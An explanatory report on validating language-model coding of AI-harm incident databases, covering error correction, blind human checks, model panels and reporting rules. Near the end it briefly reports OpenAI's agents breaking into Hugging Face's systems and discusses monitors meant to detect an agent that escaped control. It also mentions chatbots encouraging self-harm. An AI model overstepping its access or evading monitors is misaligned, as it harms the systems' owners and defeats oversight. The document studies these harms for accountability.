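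Hate speech is a subjective category, and the seven models didn't include Claude or Gemini, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to incident reports. People's estimates also vary with the set-up, but in the closest comparison the models' estimates varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile, which seems right.

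Trends are more reliable than counts if the same model codes every year with the same instructions, because a constant error affects each year in much the same way. Reiter and colleagues add that the error must actually be constant. It may change if a provider changes a model without changing its name, or if the texts change. For example, if users start writing more fiction about self-harm, a coder that confuses fiction with real distress will report a rise in distress. When an organisation switches models, the remedy is to recode the old material with the new one, as the MIT team did when it changed its severity scale in 2025.

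### A correction applied to 6,639 incidents

The largest attempt to correct incident counts in this way comes from computer security. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten most important risks in software built on language models, mainly by expert vote. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the experts' vote with 6,639 recorded incidents, of which 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 were reports of AI harm from the AIAAIC Repository. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) voted on which of 20 categories each incident belonged to.

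One reviewer then checked 1,200 cases, labelling each one before he saw the models' votes and making a final decision afterwards. His first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but he overrode the consensus in only 553 cases (46%). If both figures cover all 1,200 cases, he must have switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. Some of those changes were presumably right, but they make the answer key less independent of the models than the blind first labelling suggests, and there was no second reviewer to compare it with.

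Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads, to 13% for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some systems use to look up documents. About seven in eight incidents assigned to the latter category didn't belong there. Some categories also overlap. A political deepfake could count as misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI, or a way around a safety filter that checks only text. Whichever category the models assign most often will look larger, and the other two will look smaller.

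Lambros and Wilson adjusted each category's count for precision and recall with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values. The resulting ranking is very uncertain, and many categories could plausibly fall anywhere within a span of ten or more places. Agreement between the incident ranking and the expert ranking was also uncertain, with a weighted kappa of 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

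In explaining the correction, they mistakenly write that low-precision categories get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. By the formula above, low precision lowers the count. If 100 incidents are coded into a category with 13% precision and 80% recall, the true count is 100 × 0.13 / 0.80, or about 16. The correction would raise the count only if recall were below 13%. A later passage in the paper gives the correct direction, at least for categories with precision above 50%.

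The 342 AIAAIC reports are the larger problem for anyone interested in harm to people. All 323 of the separate spot checks on precision used security incidents, and the paper has no measurement of precision for the harm reports. The model started from an assumed average precision of 50% and, for the 16 of 20 categories without a direct measurement of recall on these reports, an assumed recall of about 1%. Taken at face value, those two assumptions would count each flagged report in those categories as about 50 real ones (0.5 / 0.01). The wide ranges reflect some of this uncertainty, but the centre of each range still depends on guesses. Misinformation ranks second by incidents and 13th by expert vote, and Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that its high incident rank relies on these reports.

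They also tested whether stronger models would change the result. The original classification scored 0.863 on balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. Four "frontier" models scored between 0.691 and 0.744, and none produced a clearly better ranking. But three of the four had taken part in the original vote, and the fourth, Mistral Large, dates from 2024. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

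The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the original classifier rejected any incidents as irrelevant. According to one passage, it placed 2,394 incidents outside all 20 categories, but another says it never did so, even though about 38% of the checked cases belonged outside them. If the second account is correct, every irrelevant incident inflated some category's count.

### When one entry contains thousands of harms

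A coder can also assign every entry to the right category and still produce a badly wrong total, because entries don't all contain the same number of harms. The pipeline that Mengesha and colleagues built, for example, starts with a "monitoring question" that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harm to count and over what period. One such question is how many conversations in a given year had a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

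A model classifies each database entry by whether it fits the question and estimates the lowest and highest number of harms the entry could represent. The pipeline then adds up those ranges. The model's kappas with human coders, given earlier, measure agreement only on whether entries fit the question, but the total also depends on the number of harms per entry. The human coders estimated that number too, but the paper doesn't report how closely their estimates matched the model's.

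The results for self-harm depend almost entirely on what one counts:

| Source | What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms, as estimated by the model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| AI Incident Database | Matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database | Matching entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor | Matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor | Individual cases, without composites and duplicates | 1 | 3 |

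Harm appears to have risen at least 5,000-fold in the first row and tripled in the third. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two composite stories. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, not how many received a bad reply. The pipeline's rules also require at least three matching entries in each year to report a trend, and 2024 had only two.

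Mengesha and colleagues treat the database figures as lower bounds and don't base their conclusion on them. They combine OpenAI's published figures with estimates of chatbot use to estimate that about 2.4 million conversations had a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Meanwhile, conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. On these estimates, the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third.

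I trust the direction of that change more than the levels. The calculation applies OpenAI's results to every company's chatbot. It also takes the share of bad responses from conversations that OpenAI selected as challenging, which probably overstates the share in ordinary ones.

### Errors that enter before coding

Even a perfect coder can only count the harms that reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of all harms got through each stage, the database would contain fewer than 2% of them (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%). If journalists then became more interested in AI stories and 75% got through the reporting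 stage, the number of recorded incidents would rise by half with no change in harm.

The losses are also very uneven. A chatbot that writes something shocking to an American user may go viral and draw a statement from the company. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news, because no single victim can see the pattern. Comparing the number of entries for the two kinds of harm therefore mostly shows how newsworthy they are. The prevalence correction can't fix this, because it adjusts only for errors on texts a coder has read.

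Databases can also count one event several times. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may treat a later article about the same event as a new one. Coverage of a serious case often continues for years, so a death, a lawsuit and a settlement could become three incidents. The monitor's check for duplicates evidently misses some. When the researchers removed composites and duplicates from the 77 self-harm entries for 2025, only three individual cases were left. Duplicates particularly distort trends because the cases that attract the most attention produce the most duplicates.

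A complete and accurate count can still mislead if use of the technology is growing. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and reports of injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance these vehicles drove rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Few other AI harms have even a rough measure of use comparable to miles driven, so it is hard to say whether most systems are becoming more dangerous or are just being used more.

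### Conclusions that change with the model and the prompt

Researchers often use coded data to compare groups, for example to see whether one company's products cause more privacy harm than another's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such comparisons are wrong. They define "LLM hacking" as reaching a false conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intended it.

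One study used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from published social science. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with a model's. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The study counted the model's conclusion as wrong if only one set of labels showed a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

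Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. On one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

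A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this fell to 70%. A reader who sees only the final combination can't tell how many the researcher tried.

These percentages may overstate the problem for current models. GPT-4o was the strongest model tested, and larger models made fewer errors. The study also counts a result as wrong if it moves from just below the threshold for significance to just above it, even though the data may have changed little. But the researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which made the task easier than classifying real incident reports. The spread that Reiter and colleagues found in 2026 also included GPT-5.4,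 so the choice of model still matters.

### Using a small human-coded sample

Instead of choosing between a few hundred careful human codes and thousands of cheap model codes, researchers can combine them. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. A model codes everything, people code a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample corrects the model's total. In the notation that Fiedler uses for a recent version, slightly simplified, the estimate is

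θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p_all − p_sample)

Ȳ is the share of the sample that people put in the category. The share that the model put in the category is p_sample for that sample and p_all for the rest of the data. The number λ sets how much weight the model gets.

Suppose a model codes 10,000 incident reports and finds financial loss in 30% of them. People code a random sample of 400 and find it in 22%, while the model finds it in 28% of the same 400. With λ = 1, the estimate is 22 + (30 − 28) = 24%. The model overcounted by six points on the 400 reports that people also coded, so the method subtracts six points from the model's overall 30%.

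If the model and the people disagreed on 40 of the 400 reports, combining their codes would reduce the margin of error from about ±4 points with the human codes alone to about ±3. Getting the same improvement without the model would take about 300 more human-coded reports. If the model were useless, the method would set λ close to zero and rely almost entirely on the human sample, so a bad model would do little damage to the estimate.

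For rare harms, a simple random sample is wasteful, since 400 conversations with a harm rate of 0.5% would contain about two harmful ones. Design-based supervised learning lets people check some texts more often than others, as long as the researchers know each text's chance of selection. Baumann and colleagues describe it as combining the model's codes with the human ones to produce corrected codes. In its simplest form, the corrected code for a text is

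Ỹ = Ŷ + (S / π)(Y − Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the model's code, Y is the human code, π is the text's chance of selection, and S is 1 if a person checked it and 0 otherwise. An error found in a text that had a one-in-fifty chance of selection counts 50 times, because it stands for about 50 similar errors that nobody checked.

This works well in the example of 100,000 conversations. Suppose people read 500 of the 1,445 flagged conversations and 2,000 of the 98,555 unflagged ones:

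| Group | Checked | Errors one would expect to find | Each error stands for | Change to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 of 1,445 | 344 false flags | 2.89 | −994 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 of 98,555 | 1 missed case | 49.3 | +49 |

The corrected count is 1,445 − 994 + 49 = 500, which is right. The margin of error is roughly ±0.1 percentage points, compared with about ±0.3 for 2,500 human codes chosen purely at random. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missed cases. If the readers happened to find three missed cases instead of one, the estimate would rise to about 600.

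The correction can make researchers miss real differences between groups. Baumann and colleagues found that simply mixing human and model labels produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Correcting the estimates reduced this rate to around that of human labels alone, but increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

On average, using only 1,000 human labels worked better than any method that combined them with the model's labels, and led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. This advantage may not hold for rare harms, because a thousand random conversations would contain about five harmful ones, too few for almost any comparison.

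These methods all correct the model towards the human coders, so they assume that the human code is right. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question this assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They and 13 models coded texts from 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the three human coders had an average alpha of 0.61 with one another, and all but the oldest model had between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. The models also disagreed most on the texts that people disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many apparent model errors reflect ambiguity in the texts.

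This is a fair criticism of treating one person's labels as the truth, but raw model counts can still be inaccurate, because a model can agree well with people and yet overcount.

For ambiguous texts, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. Suppose 150 of 1,000 incident reports are clearly severe and another 100 could reasonably be coded either way. The share of severe reports is then 15% if none of the ambiguous ones are counted and 25% if they all are. To avoid having people read every text, the researchers use disagreement between models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then correct those predictions with a human-checked random sample. The human check is essential because models can make the same mistake, as several apparently did with the EU risk tiers in the MIT pilot. When all of them do, an ambiguous report will look clear and the range will be too narrow.

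## Checks on records that language models help to build

Statistical corrections fail if the people checking the model's work have accepted its mistakes, which happens easily. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions, mostly about vaccination and COVID-19. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.47 when compared with the majority vote of workers who had no help, but 0.79 when compared with workers who saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions.

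The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Workers marked 4 of 200 quotations as mentioning basing a vaccine decision on data when they had no suggestions, and 19 when they did. Workers with suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. They were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist suggestions better.

### Coding before seeing the model's answer

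The remedy is for people to code a sample before they see the model's answers, using software that locks their codes. *RITE* (2026), a test of how AI shopping agents cope with faulty tools, did this for 100 attempts at a task. Three people judged each attempt before seeing the model's verdict and reasons. By majority vote, they judged 89 attempts successful, while the model accepted only 69. The model was stricter in 22 of the 24 disagreements. If the judges had seen the verdicts first, they might have accepted many of them and missed this pattern.

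Leaving the model's answer out of the coder's file is safer than asking the coder not to look at it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, the outside coder received a form without the automatic results or the name of the experimental condition.

Blind checks can also expose ordinary software faults. In *MIRROR* (2026), one of the researchers checked 420 automatic labels with the scores hidden and disagreed with 42. In 40 of those cases, the software had failed to extract the tested model's answer correctly. A harm database's software could similarly misread a model's reply and store the wrong severity level.

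Showing people the model's codes can be useful once they have locked their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this in a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers, and the model found several examples that people had overlooked. A database that does the same should keep both the first and the revised codes, so that others can see how much the model changed people's minds. The OWASP reviewer's blind labels were informative for this reason.

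Blind coding doesn't correct people's own mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared codes for educators' messages without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The expert preferred the human code 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, not a significant difference. In several categories, the expert preferred the model's reading even though the human coders had agreed with one another. A similar expert review is a sensible second check on consensus labels, at least for categories that will appear in a headline.

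### What the model sees when it codes

A model's score on the cases used to write its prompt is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. The revised prompts in the MIT pilot had this problem. Researchers can avoid it by setting some cases aside at the start, writing the prompt with the others, and running the final version once on the reserved cases. If they then revise the prompt, they need new cases for the next test.

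Fixing prompts in advance limits how much researchers can change their results by rewording them. Baumann and colleagues found that, by choosing among models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could hide 98% of real differences between groups and reverse 68% of them. They recommend registering the model and prompt beforehand and reporting every combination tried. Common practice falls far short of this; of the 85 papers in their review that recommended using models as coders, 48 disregarded validation altogether.

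Recent incidents make the best reserved cases, because a model is less likely to have seen them, or even their published codes, in training.

Coding each record in a fresh context addresses self-attribution bias. The model rates each report or transcript in a new request that contains no earlier ratings, and it reviews any rating in another new request. The main evidence comes from Khullar and colleagues, who found a large difference between fresh and continuing conversations when models rated computer code. This check takes little extra work, but a model in a fresh context may still favor familiar wording, and it will still make the same reading errors.

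To guard against leniency towards particular developers, a program can replace "Anthropic" and "Claude" with "Company A" and "System A" before the model classifies the harm by type and severity. Leaving out the names worked in the spreadsheet experiment by Betley and colleagues, but the task there was to choose the best answer, which differs from rating an injury.

A coder needs names to record who developed and who deployed a system, so severity has to be coded in a separate step with the names hidden. To find out whether names affect the codes, a database's staff could have the model code a few hundred reports twice, once with the names and once with them replaced, and compare the results. This requires no human codes, though somebody should check that replacing the names hasn't removed a relevant fact.

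### Panels of models

Another possibility is to have models from several developers code each report and take the majority vote. This limits the influence of any one company's model and removes errors peculiar to it, but not the many errors that the models share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 people supplied the reference answer for each pair. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

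n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The same correction for clustering reduced the MIT pilot's 100 severity ratings to the equivalent of far fewer independent ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

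The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. If the models had made their errors independently, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the models' errors might be less correlated on easier material. But difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on this set, or 13.5% with a finer measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which by the same formula makes them worth about 3.5 votes. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, which an organisation would most want on a panel, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs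 as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different type of automated judge made mostly the same errors as language models, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained little.

A panel of models is still useful for finding difficult cases, because the models tend to disagree on them, but a unanimous vote is weak evidence that a code is right. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the models' shared errors, and for harm coding, people still have to code those examples. If one of the models comes from the company named in a report, the database should publish that model's vote separately or leave it out.

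### When a model may replace a human coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding when a model is good enough to use instead of another person. It avoids the unfair comparison in the MIT pilot, because it scores the model and each person against the same remaining people:

1. At least three people and the model code the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen reports.
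2. The researchers set aside one person, here called Ana. For each report, they count how many of the others agree with Ana and how many agree with the model.
3. They calculate the share of reports on which Ana does at least as well as the model, and the share on which the model does at least as well as Ana. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether Ana's share minus the model's share is reliably below an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. The paper uses 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
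5. They repeat this for each person and adjust for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana does better than the model on 16 of 100 reports, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 72. Ana does at least as well as the model on 88% of reports, and the model does at least as well as Ana on 84%. The difference is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.05. If Ana is an expert, the allowance is 0.2, and the model wins because the difference is three standard errors below that. With an allowance of 0.1, the difference would be only about one standard error below, and the model would not win. Passing therefore means the model isn't much worse than an expert, given how much less it costs.

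In the experiments, at least one model passed the test on nine of ten datasets. The models are old now, but one result still matters for harm coding. Experts had judged the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people, and GPT-4o passed on the data as a whole. When Calderon and colleagues examined ten aspects of support separately, every model failed on four of them, and the difficult aspects often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A database's maintainers should therefore run the test on each category they intend to publish.

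A model can pass the test while missing every case in a rare category. Suppose 5 of 100 reports are severe, three experts agree on every report, and a model marks everything "not severe". Each expert beats the model on 5 reports and ties on 95, so the difference is only 0.05, and the model passes even with the strictest allowance. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced categories, and anyone coding severity should use it.

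The original test also requires the same people to code all the reports, or at least large shared batches of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It replaces one human code per report with the model's and measures how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, it allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to rise by at most a tenth. If the human coders' alpha is 0.70, the mixed group's must be reliably above about 0.67. The model that never found a severe case would fail because the experts agreed perfectly, so the test would allow no fall in alpha.

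About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 35% of combinations with one standard prompt and in 47% with each model's best prompt. The second figure is probably slightly too high, for the same reason as the best-prompt result in the MIT pilot. Both tests need at least three human codes per report, so the pilot's two reviewers would not have been enough. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and the human coders both make.

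### How many cases to check

Suppose a database expects about 80% of its "severe" ratings to be correct and wants to estimate this precision to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The number of severe ratings to check is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

Here p is the expected precision and d is the margin of error. A margin of 10 points would require 62 cases, while a margin of 2.5 points would require 984.

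Missed cases are harder to rule out. Suppose people independently identify 60 severe cases and the model has found all of them. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would still find all 60 about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score doesn't rule out a miss rate of around 5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 severe cases, all found by the model. If one conversation in 200 is severe, a person would have to read about 12,000 conversations chosen at random to find 60 severe ones.

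The practical answer is again to check more of the reports that are likely to be severe and weight the results. In this invented database of 2,000 reports, people check 450:

| Model's rating | Reports | Checked | Severe cases found | Each stands for | Estimated severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Borderline | 300 | 150 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Low | 1,600 | 200 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
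| **Total** | **2,000** | **450** | **96** | | **118** |

The model found 80 of an estimated 118 severe cases, a recall of 68%. Without the weights, its recall would appear to be 80 out of 96, or 83%. A simple random sample of 450 reports would have contained only about 27 severe cases, too few for a good estimate.

The "low" row has one case in the 200 reports checked, which is compatible with anywhere from one to about 44 cases among all 1,600. If there were 44, recall would fall to 52%. The people checking should receive all 450 reports in random order with the ratings removed, so that they don't know which ones the model rated severe.

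### Missing evidence and contested cases

With an "insufficient evidence" option, like the "unclear" label in the early CSET annotations, coders don't have to guess when a report omits an important fact. The option also keeps unknown losses from being recorded as "negligible".

There is little direct evidence on how well models use an "insufficient evidence" option. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) let a clinician abstain on parts of a 70-item check and recorded the abstentions, but a person's use of the option doesn't show how a model would use it. The paper still gives a reason for caution, because it concerns models that are better at confirming what a clinical note contains than at noticing what it omits. The people who run a database could test their own coder by taking some well-documented reports, deleting the sentence that states the loss, and counting how often the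 coder switches to "insufficient evidence". Even if the coder does well, the option won't supply the missing fact, and overusing it would make the database less informative.

People should also read every case that the model rates as severe, along with those on which repeated runs or different models disagree. This removes false alarms from the entries that readers care about most, but it is less effective at catching errors the model makes confidently. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed a model's decisions about clinical-trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 in which the model had least confidence and all 24 chosen at random from the rest. The paper estimates that the result is about as accurate as fully manual coding, but 24 correct answers out of 24 are still consistent with an error rate as high as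 about 12%. People therefore also need to check a random sample of apparently ordinary cases, and it should contain more than 24.

Victims and named companies may know facts that no journalist reported, so a database should let them contest an entry. To allow this, it would have to publish the passage each code is based on, accept evidence, assign each objection to a person and keep a public log of changes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, asks developers to create channels for reports from affected third parties. Such channels help people report an incident, but they don't give them a right to correct how it was coded. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

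A right to object could also make the totals less accurate. Suppose a database rates 100 entries too high and 100 too low, so the errors balance. Companies get 40 of the high ratings corrected, but victims, who may not know the database exists, get only 5 of the low ones corrected. The database then has 155 errors instead of 200, but it understates severity overall. Editors could reduce this effect by contacting victims or their lawyers, and by publishing how many objections came from each side.

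### Changes of model and prompt

To guard against false trends, a database should record the exact model version, settings, full instructions and date for every code. It should also save the text the model read, since news articles change and disappear. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and recommend version-locked evaluation, which keeps the model version fixed so that results remain comparable.

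If recoding all the old cases with a new model costs too much, the old and new models can both code a few hundred cases from different years. Comparing the results shows roughly how much of a new trend comes from the switch. People still have to check a sample, because the two models can disagree and both be wrong.

Recoding incidents with a newer model could apply more hindsight to old incidents than to recent ones, even with the same prompt. The model may have learned in training how an old lawsuit ended, while for recent cases it has only the first news reports.

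### Databases, companies, outsiders and the law

Public databases could adopt nearly all of these checks now, because they already have the reports and can have them recoded without anyone's permission. Outside researchers can also recode the reports. Companies could apply the checks to their chatbots' conversations, but readers would have to trust the companies' account of the results.

Some outside evaluators are beginning to get better access. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims, and they have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal focuses on the monitors that watch a company's own AI agents. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. An evaluator might test whether the monitors cover every internal use and would detect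 an agent that had escaped control.

Similar access to customers' conversations would fill the gap left by Anthropic's study. An evaluator could draw a new random sample, have people and another company's model classify the conversations, and publish only the totals. The proposal doesn't cover such access, and users would reasonably want to know who was reading their conversations.

Reporting laws also depend on classification, because somebody has to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the mandatory reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation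 or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the largest models to have safety protocols, regular audits and a process for reporting incidents, and it created an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the reports will be unreliable until someone develops standards for AI incident reporting, since none exist. They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

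GovAI recommends that the rules cover near misses and internal use, specify which data developers must preserve, and require independent investigations of serious cases. Neither its seven recommendations nor Matias and Zhang's proposals address whether a developer may let its own model decide that an event falls below the threshold. The rules should cover that decision, because the developer has a strong interest in the outcome. As Hoefer points out, a candid report can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

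The US agencies' guidance comes closer to the subject. It asks developers to set criteria and severity scores for incidents, to work with independent auditors, and to validate the monitors that watch for unexpected activity. When a monitor is itself a language model, validating it is much the same task as validating a model coder. However, NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work, and no developer has to follow the guidance. In March 2026 NIST (2026) described validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still nascent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists evidence collection and information sharing among its plans. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

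Without waiting for a full standard, regulators could require any company that reports a model-coded figure to name the model, supply the prompt and include the results of a blind human check. In serious cases, they could also ask for the original transcript and code it themselves.

### What the checks cost

The human work is the main expense. An alternative annotator test with three people and 100 reports takes 300 separate codings. The 246 checks of precision and the 450 in the weighted sample bring the total to 996, or about 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Some reports could serve more than one purpose, which would reduce the total, but changing the model means repeating part of the work. Six or seven weeks of an expert's time is a serious expense for a small non-profit database, though very little for a company with millions of users.

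At one minute each, coding the 1.5 million conversations in Anthropic's study by hand would have taken one person about 25,000 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work. People couldn't have read most of them, so without a model they would realistically have gone uncoded. If a model finds a pattern of chatbots confirming users' delusions, the company can investigate it even if many of the flags are false.

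To estimate how often AI incidents involve a common harm, such as financial loss, an organisation could have people code a few hundred randomly chosen reports instead of having a model code them all, and publish that estimate. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone produced false differences between groups only about 10% of the time, much less often than human and model labels mixed without correction. People who run a database but don't have the resources for any checks can still use a model to make the reports searchable, and leave out the totals.
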